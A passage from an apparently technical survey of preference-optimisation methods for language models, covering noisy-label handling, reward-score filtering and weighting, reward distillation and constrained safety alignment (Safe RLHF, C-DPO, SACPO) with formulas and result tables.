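The methods so far assume that the labels are right. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), first released as wDPO, uses the policy's own margins to look for labels that may be wrong. It combines two controls, both recalculated for each batch of training pairs.

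The first control mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

$$(1-w)\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m)\big] + w\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta m)\big].$$

The difference between these two losses is exactly $-\beta m$, so pairs with more negative margins look more suspect. CompassDPO gives nonzero $w$ to the few most suspect pairs and limits the average $w$ in a batch to 0.3. It leaves this control off for the first 30% of training because early margins are unreliable, and without that delay it could do worse than DPO.

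Mixing changes the push on the margin from $\sigma(-\beta m)$ to $\sigma(-\beta m) - w$, apart from the common factor $\beta$. With $\beta m = -1$, the push is 0.73 at $w = 0$. Setting $w = 0.3$ weakens it to 0.43, and setting $w = 1$ reverses it to −0.27, so training favours the response that the annotators rejected.

The second control limits the influence of pairs with very high losses. It pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile partway down to that value. The pull is stronger when a larger share of the batch has small or negative margins.

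Liu and colleagues trained on about 27,000 safety comparisons after reversing some of the labels. The table shows results for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and includes Dr.DPO, an earlier method designed to resist unreliable pairs. "Safer" is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred response. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged.

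| Method | Safer, no labels reversed | Safer, 30% reversed | Unsafe, no labels reversed | Unsafe, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO was the most robust, but Dr.DPO achieved most of the same improvement over DPO. With Llama-3-8B and no reversed labels, the same classifier flagged 4.5% of CompassDPO's answers and 4.4% of Dr.DPO's. When Liu and colleagues tested each control separately, limiting high losses helped more than mixing labels, so detecting wrong labels probably contributed the smaller part of the benefit.

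A model can score better on these measures by refusing more often. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, CompassDPO refused more often than DPO, though less often than Dr.DPO. Removing high-loss pairs instead of reducing their influence made the model slightly safer still, but it increased unnecessary refusals and lowered scores for knowledge and conversation. Some of the highest-loss pairs were evidently difficult but correctly labelled.

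### What the gates measure

All four methods use values that DPO training already produces, so they add little computation. Gate-DPO adds less than 5% to training time, and HyPO and CompassDPO add almost nothing.

| Method | Measurement | Effect on the gradient | Fixed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-DPO | Rejected response's current token probabilities | Weakens the push on the rejected response | No |
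| MinorDPO | Whether the rejected response is below its reference probability | Removes the push on the rejected response | Yes |
| HyPO | Whether the reference model favours the rejected response | Strengthens both pushes | Yes |
| CompassDPO | Margins and losses compared with the rest of the batch | Weakens or reverses both pushes | No |

None of these quantities measures quality, and a low probability for one answer doesn't show that the model rarely misbehaves. A 100-token harmful answer with an average token probability of 0.05 will almost certainly never appear word for word, but the model may still give harmful answers in other words quite often. Gate-DPO would almost stop training against the recorded answer, even though that training might have made the other harmful answers less likely too.

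Gate-DPO may also miss the most damaging form of displacement. In the experiment where DPO destroyed models' refusals, the models had written both responses, and a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. In the Baichuan2 mathematics pairs, for example, the model gave its own preferred answers an average log-probability of −0.36 per token, a geometric mean probability of 0.70. At that level, the sequence-level gate is fully open. A 100-token response would have to lose about 190 units of log-probability before the gate fell to one half, and the model could have stopped refusing well before then.

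A model's probabilities can reveal a conflict with a preference label, but deciding which is right requires judging the two responses themselves. HyPO and CompassDPO show this limit most clearly because they respond to such conflicts in opposite ways: HyPO trains harder on the label, while CompassDPO trains less on it. HyPO detects the conflict from the reference model's probabilities, and CompassDPO from how the policy has moved away from the reference model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors when the reference model is right and the label is wrong. CompassDPO may train too little on a correct label that is hard for the model to learn.

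## Filtering, weighting and setting targets with an external score

When a preference label conflicts with the policy's own probabilities, an external score provides further evidence about which response is better. Developers use these scores to choose or label pairs, weight each pair's loss, or set the margin a pair should reach.

### What a score does to the optimum

Suppose a scorer rates the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$. The table gives the slope of several losses at three margins. A negative slope means training widens the margin.

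| Use of the score | Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 20 | Margin 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that keeps the pair | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | −0.050 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Weight of 0.5 | $-0.5\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.001 |
| Offset of 2 | $-\log\sigma(\beta m - 2)$ | −0.088 | −0.050 | −0.012 |
| Soft label | $-0.88\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.12\log\sigma(-\beta m)$ | −0.038 | 0 | +0.010 |
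| Squared target | $(\beta m - 2)^2$ | −0.400 | 0 | +0.400 |

A filter doesn't change the loss of the pairs it keeps, so a pair that always gets the same label still has no finite optimum. Multiplying the loss by a positive weight doesn't create one either. For a pair trained alone with plain gradient descent, a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as halving the number of steps. Late in training, this lowers the margin by about $(\log 2)/\beta$, or 7 units at $\beta = 0.1$. Weights matter more in a full dataset, where pairs share parameters and a pair with a larger weight has more influence on them when gradients conflict.

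The last two losses do have a finite optimum, at $\beta m = 2$, or a margin of 20. The soft-label loss reaches this optimum by treating the score gap as a Bradley-Terry prediction. A gap of 2 implies that 88% of people would prefer the first response, so the loss gives the opposite label a weight of 12%.

An offset does not give DPO a target, though the two are easy to confuse. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes several earlier methods, including ODPO, a version of DPO with an offset, with one formula that subtracts a "target margin" inside the logistic function. But subtracting 2 only moves the DPO curve 20 units to the right, so the loss still falls forever and the policy has to move further before the gradient fades.

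### Dropping pairs that the policy has outgrown

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto et al., 2024) uses a reward model as a hard gate. Before each epoch, the policy generates a new answer to every prompt. If the reward model scores that answer above the dataset's preferred response, the algorithm discards the pair for the rest of training. Ordinary DPO then runs on the remaining pairs.

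The filter does not use the rejected response. Morimura and colleagues argue that suppressing a good answer does little harm, because a model can usually write many other good ones. Raising the probability of a poor "preferred" answer is worse, since that probability has to come from other responses, including better ones.

To test this, they built a high-quality dataset in which the preferred response was the best of 16 samples, and a low-quality one in which it was the better of two. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model with filtered DPO on an equal mixture of the two. This model did about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on the high-quality data alone. The filter's reward model had only 160 million parameters and was trained on the same mixed pairs, so the filter needed no extra labels. However, filtered DPO ran for up to ten epochs, compared with five for DPO.

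A second test used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A quarter of the responses came from Anthropic's dialogue data, and the model wrote the rest. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. On helpfulness prompts, DPO won 54.3% of comparisons and filtered DPO 62.8%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%.

Reward models smaller than the policy worked better for filtering than larger ones. This result contradicts some earlier research and remains unexplained. Requiring the new answer to win by a clear margin before discarding a pair made the results worse.

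These gains are in answer quality, but the surviving pairs still go through the DPO loss, which can lower the probability of both responses. The filter could also discard good pairs if the policy starts writing text that the reward model overrates, because the policy's answers would then outscore sound preferred responses.

### Thresholds and close pairs

In the CuratorKIT library, a judge model rates both responses on qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and averages each response's ratings into a score between 0 and 1. The gate keeps a pair only if the preferred response clears a threshold (0.7 in one example configuration) and the rejected response falls below it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues drop pairs in which both responses clear the threshold because they consider the contrast too weak for a model to learn much from.

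However, a threshold is a crude measure of contrast. This gate keeps a pair scored 0.71 and 0.69 but drops one scored 0.95 and 0.75, even though the second pair's scores are further apart.

Close pairs near the threshold are also sensitive to scoring noise. Suppose the true scores are 0.71 and 0.69, the threshold is 0.70, and the judge adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each true score is then 0.2 standard deviations from the threshold. The better response scores above 0.70 with probability 0.579, and the worse one does so with probability 0.421. If the judge's scores also decide which response counts as preferred, the share of surviving pairs with the wrong order is

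$$\frac{0.421^2}{0.579^2 + 0.421^2} \approx 0.35.$$

The threshold keeps about half of such pairs, and 35% of those are reversed. Labelling every pair by the higher score, without a threshold, would reverse 39%, so the threshold hardly helps here.

A gate that required the two measured scores to differ by at least 0.10 would do better. It would keep only 17% of these close pairs, although 26% of those kept would be reversed. It would still keep 92% of pairs whose true scores differ by 0.20, with almost none reversed.

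The threshold is more useful as a check on someone else's labels. If annotators had already labelled these close pairs with 75% accuracy, and their mistakes were unrelated to the judge's, the gate would cut the share of wrong labels from 25% to 15%. CuratorKIT can also have a model rewrite a preferred response that scored too low, and the same judge then scores the new version. Each attempt is another chance for the judge to pass a poor answer by mistake.

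### Labelling fresh responses

A scorer can also label responses that the policy has just written. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model they were about to train write several answers to each of 120,000 prompts. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred response and a random one became the rejected response.

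Sun and colleagues used the same reward model to judge the final results, so the scorer was perfect by design. They could therefore compare training methods without the added problem of a flawed scorer. After DPO on these pairs, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 70.5% of comparisons with its starting version, and a 70-billion-parameter one won 81.7%.

They then trained the larger model in rounds, using a loss that replaces DPO's labels with score targets. At the start of each round, the current policy became the new reference model. In one version, the policy also generated a new batch of pairs at the start of each round, and in the other it sampled new answers throughout training. Both versions improved with every round. With continuous sampling, the win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. Fresh labels let a policy keep improving as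 it moves far from its original reference, at least when the same scorer is used to judge the results.

### Keeping or removing pairs with small reward gaps

Researchers disagree about which existing pairs to keep. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) scores each pair by the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards under a separate, preference-trained model. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, on the theory that models learn more from hard examples. Qi and colleagues then ran DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

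| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest gaps, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |

Selecting data with small gaps beat random selection on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the data also beat training on the full set, so part of the gain there may come from shorter training.

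The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. Qi and colleagues point out that, for pairs with positive gaps, DPO's gradient weight increases as the gap approaches zero. But they calculate the gap with one model and train another, for which every pair has the same weight at the start of training.

In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite rule. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs by mixing in responses to other prompts and reversing the labels. One filter removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps under the policy being trained. The team's own filter removed any pair whose gradient pointed against the average gradient of the other pairs in the same update. Neither filter uses an external score. The table shows accuracy at ranking clean test pairs,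 averaged over five runs.

| Method | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.9% | 50.1% | 43.0% |
| Random 10% removed | 54.2% | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Lowest gaps removed, 10% | 56.5% | 54.4% | 48.6% |
| Opposing gradients removed | 56.8% | 55.4% | 52.0% |

Removing more of the low-gap pairs helped under heavy corruption, but less than the gradient filter did. But the gradient filter needs most pairs to be sound, because otherwise the average gradient points the wrong way.

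The improvement in ranking did not lead the models to write better answers. On two tests of how well their answers followed instructions, all the methods scored within 1.5 percentage points of each other. On a third test, which used implicit rewards to rank answers to precise instructions, plain DPO beat both filters at every level of corruption. With 40% of pairs corrupted, plain DPO scored 56.4%, compared with 50.5% for the low-gap filter and 45.6% for the gradient filter.

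The two studies conflict less than their rules suggest. Qi and colleagues rank pairs by signed gap, with negative gaps first. These pairs are hard examples when most labels are correct, but if many labels were reversed, a good selector model would give the mislabelled pairs the most negative gaps, and the method would fill its selected 10% with them. Qi and colleagues' main experiments do not test corrupted labels. A cautious version could exclude strongly negative gaps and favour small positive ones, but neither study tried this.

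### Weights from a reward model

Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO), introduced by Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, keeps every pair and changes its weight. Rho first trains a reward model on the preference data. For each pair, let $\Delta r$ be the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The method multiplies the DPO loss by

$$w = \begin{cases} \sigma(c\,\Delta r)/\sigma(\Delta r) & \text{if } \Delta r > -\tau, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

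The coefficient $c$ depends on the size of the gap:

$$c = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}{1 + \dfrac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\, e^{\lambda(|\Delta r| - \tau)}}.$$

The weight is close to $c_{\max}$ for small gaps, equals 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and approaches $c_{\min}$ for large gaps. Rho is designed to learn more from close pairs and less from obvious ones. The table gives the weights for $c_{\max} = 4$, $\tau = 7$, $c_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$. The first two values come from one of Rho's experiments, and the other two are illustrative.

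| Reward gap | −10 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.99 |

At these settings, MADPO gives correctly ordered pairs nearly equal weights but almost removes from training the pairs where the reward model moderately disagrees with the label. It therefore behaves much like a soft filter for suspect labels.

#### The best margin under MADPO

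Rho proves that the best margin satisfies $\beta m = c\,\Delta r$, assuming both label orders occur as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For a gap of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives a margin of 80, four times DPO's. The method therefore pushes the policy further from its reference on close pairs. If the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the weight is a constant and there is still no finite optimum.

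The result also fails for obvious pairs once the second line of the weight formula applies. With a gap of 10, $c$ is 0.5, so $\beta m$ should be 5. But the rare reversed label has a gap of −10 and a weight of 1, which moves the optimum back to 9.99 and removes almost all of the damping.

The second line stops the weight from growing too large. Without it, a gap of −10 would have a weight of about 147. Rho showed the danger by reversing the labels of pairs with large gaps until these pairs made up 30% of the training data. The uncapped version's gradients grew by orders of magnitude, while the capped version's stayed close to DPO's. The cap provides only numerical stability, since the capped version still trains on the most clearly reversed labels at full weight.

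#### The summarisation results

Rho trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to summarise Reddit posts and had a language model compare the summaries. MADPO's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points.

Tests of two partial versions show that the gain came mainly from changing the weights for small gaps. DPO's net win rate against the untrained model was 42% to 45%. The rate was 48% to 52% with only the damping of large gaps, and 80% to 83% with only the changed weights for small gaps. Rho attributes the gain to the model learning more from close pairs. But the small-gap group includes the pairs where the reward model contradicts the label, so removing suspect labels could explain much of the gain.

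Rho also proves a bound on how much errors in the reward model can change the loss. The bound is very loose because it contains a factor of roughly $e^{4a}$, where $a$ is the largest reward the model can give. A reward gap above 7 requires $a$ to be at least 3.5, which makes the factor more than a million.

### Matching the policy to a score gap

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which Nvidia first used for Nemotron-4 and Sun and colleagues later generalised, trains the policy to reproduce the size of the score gap $\Delta r$. It penalises the distance between the scaled margin $\beta m$ and $\eta\,\Delta r$, where $\eta$ rescales the scores, so the target margin is $\eta\,\Delta r/\beta$. Switching from a 1-point to a 10-point scale makes the targets ten times as large unless the developer lowers $\eta$ to compensate.

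The distance can be the squared difference between the two gaps or the KL divergence between the preference probabilities they imply. The KL version has the same gradient as the soft-label loss. DPO is the KL version with an infinite target, and IPO is the squared version with a target of $\beta m = 0.5$ for every pair.

Sun and colleagues compared these losses on the same scored pairs. The table gives win rates against the starting model on prompts like those used in training.

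| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL distance | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared distance | 63.3% | 72.1% |

Neither finite target beat DPO here, even with a perfect scorer, and the squared version did clearly worse. The KL version was about level with DPO on AlpacaEval prompts. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by its validation score, so any later deterioration in DPO would not affect the comparison. The results suggest that targets add little quality when a developer can stop training at the right moment.

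A finite target doesn't guarantee a stable run either. When Sun and colleagues sampled new responses during training, the squared version collapsed partway through one run, while the KL version stayed stable and its KL divergence from the reference grew more slowly. This may be because the squared loss's gradient with respect to the margin grows with a pair's distance from its target, while the KL version's never exceeds $\beta$ in magnitude.

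*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger, rather than from numerical ratings, because annotators use rating scales inconsistently. One way of sampling these judgements improved ranking accuracy but worsened the generated text. Another produced better text than DPO with fixed or score-based margins.

### Distilling reward models into the policy

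Fisch and colleagues showed that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving preferred responses almost no probability. They also showed that training moves towards such a policy in a simple bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. When the preferred and rejected responses differ in more than one word, DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. Probability shifts towards a text that repeats a single word, the one whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

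Their remedy, reward distillation, trains the policy to match a reward model's score differences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta m\big)^2,$$

where $m$ is now the log-ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. This is the squared form of RPO. A developer can compute the scores once, before training, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy.

Unlike IPO's fixed targets, score differences are also consistent with each other. Suppose response A beats B and B beats C. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO sets a margin of 5 for each comparison, so A ends up 10 above C. If annotators then confirm that A beats C, IPO sets a target of 5 for that pair as well, and the best compromise between the three targets shrinks the gap between A and C to 6.7, even though the new evidence favours A. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, distillation sets margins of 10 for A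 over B, 10 for B over C and 20 for A over C, which can all be met exactly.

#### Why a target doesn't protect both responses

A distilled target fixes the ratio of two responses' probabilities but doesn't constrain their combined probability. In the earlier three-response example, with $\beta = 0.1$, policies A and B both have zero loss when the score gap is 0.11, even though policy B almost always produces the response that is absent from the data.

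Unlike DPO, distillation doesn't need preference labels, so a developer can add pairs that include the absent response. If the scorer rates the preferred response 0.04 above the absent one, policy A fits the new pair exactly, while policy B has a loss of 0.15. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches the RLHF solution when the pairs cover every response the reference model can produce. In their experiments, they reused the original preference pairs, which cover far fewer responses.

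#### Using several reward models

A single reward model may be wrong in a consistent direction. Fisch and colleagues therefore also optimise against a set of reward models, judging the policy by whichever model gives it the smallest improvement over the reference. They approximate this goal with the loss

$$\min_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

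For each batch, the first term trains the policy towards the reward model that it already matches best. The second term averages over responses from the reference model, so it penalises the policy for lowering the probability of text that the reference model is likely to generate. This counters likelihood displacement more directly than the target does.

Fisch and colleagues' main experiment tested robustness to a misleading link between length and preference. They relabelled pairs of Reddit summaries with a reward model, whose labels they treated as the true preferences. The longer summary won 61% of the time. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. They trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

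When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models generally did best. Distilling a single reward model worked best when the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time. Adding only the KL term to ordinary DPO did not give a comparable benefit.

The five reward models helped because their errors differed. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble made from checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. The researchers also knew which bias they had planted, whereas a developer facing an unknown bias could not tailor the ensemble to it as precisely.

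The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no planted bias. Against the starting model, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons, distillation from one reward model won 65.6%, and distillation from five won 65.8%. In direct comparisons, DPO and single-model distillation each won 48.2%.

### When the scorer is wrong or the policy drifts

The effect of a scoring error depends on how the score is used. If the score filters pairs, an error wrongly keeps or drops one pair. If the score sets the target, an error of $e$ in the score gap shifts the optimal margin by $e/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 shifts the margin by 5 units and multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 148. Random errors partly cancel across a dataset, but a consistent bias towards length or confident wording does not.

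Scores computed before training cover only the recorded responses, so they cannot show when probability moves to other text. Filtered DPO uses new samples before each epoch, but only to decide which old pairs to drop, so it does not penalise the policy's new answers when they are poor.

Scoring fresh samples throughout training closes that gap but depends much more on the scorer. Sun and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing the true judge with a new reward model trained on the preference pairs. The table gives win rates for the 70-billion-parameter model on prompts like those used in training.

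| Training | Scorer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on recorded pairs | True judge's labels only | 81.7% |
| RPO with KL distance on fresh samples | True judge | 85.7% |
| RPO with KL distance on fresh samples | Learned reward model | 52.9% |

With the learned reward model, the policy barely improved on its starting point. The learned model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, a form of over-optimisation familiar from RLHF. DPO did far better with the same preference data and no separate scorer. Sun and colleagues used a basic method to train the reward model and left better methods to later work, so a stronger reward model could narrow the gap.

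Sun and colleagues could see this decline only because they had a second judge that was not used in training. The decline would not have shown up in the training loss or the learned model's ratings.

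## Constraining a second score with a multiplier

An assistant that answers every question in full will earn high scores for helpfulness, even when someone asks how to hurt another person. Developers therefore often want to raise one score while limiting another. Constrained alignment keeps the two apart, as a reward $r$ to maximise and a cost $c$ to limit, where a higher cost is worse. It seeks the policy that solves

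$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[c(x,y)] \le b.$$

The objective is the same as in RLHF, and only the limit $b$ on the expected cost is new.

### A price on cost

The standard method turns the limit into a price. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much reward a response must forfeit for each unit of cost, which gives it a net reward of $r - \lambda c$. For a fixed $\lambda$ this is the RLHF problem again, so the best policy has the familiar form:

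$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model. Response A has reward 3 and cost 2, and response B has reward 1 and cost −1. Their net rewards are $3 - 2\lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$, so A is better until $\lambda$ reaches 2/3, after which B is better. The table shows how often the best policy produces A and the resulting expected cost.

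| $\lambda$ | Net reward of A | Net reward of B | A chosen, $\beta = 1$ | Cost, $\beta = 1$ | A chosen, $\beta = 0.1$ | Cost, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 88% | 1.64 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 55% | 0.65 | 88% | 1.64 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 48% | 0.43 | 27% | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 33% | 0.00 | 0.1% | −1.00 |

If the limit is zero, the policy may choose A a third of the time. The multiplier that achieves this is 0.90 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.69 when $\beta = 0.1$.

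Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to find the right multiplier in general. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \lambda b$ that any policy can reach. This is called the dual function, and its first two derivatives are

$$g'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big].$$

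The second derivative is never negative, so the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases. A developer can therefore raise $\lambda$ when the policy's expected cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. If the policy trained for reward alone already meets the limit, the right multiplier is zero.

Minimising $g$ solves the original problem as long as some policy stays strictly below the limit. This requirement, known as Slater's condition, is easy to meet for safety constraints, since a model that refuses everything usually satisfies it.

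### Why ordinary preference labels are not enough

DPO would need pairs labelled by net reward, but annotators usually compare helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They would label A as both more helpful and more harmful. These labels don't determine which response is better at $\lambda = 0.5$, because that depends on how much more helpful and how much more harmful A is.

Comparisons reveal only differences in cost, so they cannot show whether a policy meets the limit. Someone also has to judge whether individual responses are safe.

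### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this constrained problem to language models. Their annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model is meant to give unsafe responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

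Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the expected cost instead. Training alternated between PPO updates to the policy and updates to the multiplier. After three rounds of training with new prompts and annotations, the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca model was rated by human evaluators as both more helpful and less harmful than before. Later work uses the resulting models, called Beaver, as baselines. The team's dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has become a standard test for constrained methods.

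### C-DPO and its relabelled pairs

Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, keeps the reward and cost models but replaces PPO with DPO. Each round has three steps:

1. Score both responses in every pair, and label the one with the higher $r - \lambda c$ as preferred.
2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
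3. Sample responses from the new policy, estimate their expected cost, and adjust $\lambda$.

At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

The proof that this solves the constrained problem assumes that the labels are sampled with Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from the net rewards. The implementation instead always prefers the response with the higher net reward, which discards the size of the gap. For responses A and B, every multiplier below 2/3 gives the same label and every multiplier above it gives the opposite one, so no value trains the policy to choose A a third of the time. Across a large dataset, a small change in $\lambda$ flips only some of the labels, so the policy can still change gradually. But each label is still deterministic, so the DPO loss again has no finite optimum.

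Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 15,000 pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with a cost limit of zero. They then scored five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on reward labels | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 |
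| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 |

The multiplier settled near 0.4, where C-DPO kept about two thirds of DPO's reward and met the cost limit. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is less informative, because that model started from a different base and its cost was far below the limit. The training labels and test scores also came from the same reward and cost models.

### SACPO's successive stages

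Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid relabelling by splitting the exponential in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$. If $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward alone, then

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_r(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, c(x,y)\right).$$

This is the solution to another RLHF problem, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $-c$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the KL coefficient. Their method, SACPO, therefore runs DPO twice. It trains on helpfulness labels with coefficient $\beta$, then uses the resulting policy as the new reference and trains on harmlessness labels with coefficient $\beta/\lambda$.

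In the example with $\beta = 1$, the helpfulness stage gives A log-odds of 2 over B. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the harmlessness stage subtracts 2.7. The final log-odds are −0.7, so the model chooses A a third of the time, as required.

SACPO needs no reward or cost model, and the two datasets can contain different prompts. The stages can also use different training methods, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a good or bad mark for each response instead of pairs. In theory, the order of the stages does not matter, but only with the KL penalty and when each stage reaches its exact optimum. A short DPO run does not reach it, so the order can matter in practice.

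The main weakness is that the developer must choose $\lambda$ in advance. Wachi and colleagues prove that the right value is at most the objective value lost by switching from the best permitted policy to some safer one, divided by how far that safer policy is below the limit. With $\beta = 1$ and a safer policy that always chooses B, this bound is 1.3, while the true value is 0.90. For a real model, developers would have to estimate both quantities in this ratio, and a loose bound leaves a wide range to search. A practical variant, P-SACPO, adjusts the balance after training by merging the parameters of two models.

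According to Wachi and colleagues, SACPO made Alpaca-7B both more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. A later comparison put a Safe RLHF model ahead.

### Finding the multiplier before training

One-shot dual optimisation finds $\lambda$ first and trains the constrained policy once. It works because the dual function has a closed form that depends only on the reference model:

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda b.$$

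A developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them, and searches for the value of $\lambda$ that minimises this expression. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) describes two versions of this method. MoCAN uses reward and cost models, while PeCAN replaces them with two policies, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety. The multiplier is fixed before the final policy is trained, so it cannot oscillate during training.

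The search is hard when $\beta$ is small, because the estimate then depends mostly on the best few samples and can miss good responses that the reference model rarely produces. Chittepu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the estimated multiplier, but one of its terms contains $e^{4(R + \Lambda C)/\beta}$, where $R$ and $C$ are the largest possible reward and cost and $\Lambda$ is the largest multiplier considered. If all three equal 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $e^{80}$, so the bound is useless at common settings.

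Chittepu and colleagues used the multiplier $\lambda$ to choose among answers sampled from a frozen model (best-of-$N$ sampling), with no DPO training. The chosen answers exceeded the cost limit when $\lambda$ was below their estimate, and met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary when it was above. This supports their calculation of $\lambda$, but a policy trained with DPO may respond to it differently.

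### Primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, train with a fixed multiplier or update it between rounds of DPO. They begin with a policy $\pi_r$ trained by ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels. Solving the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ for the cost gives

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

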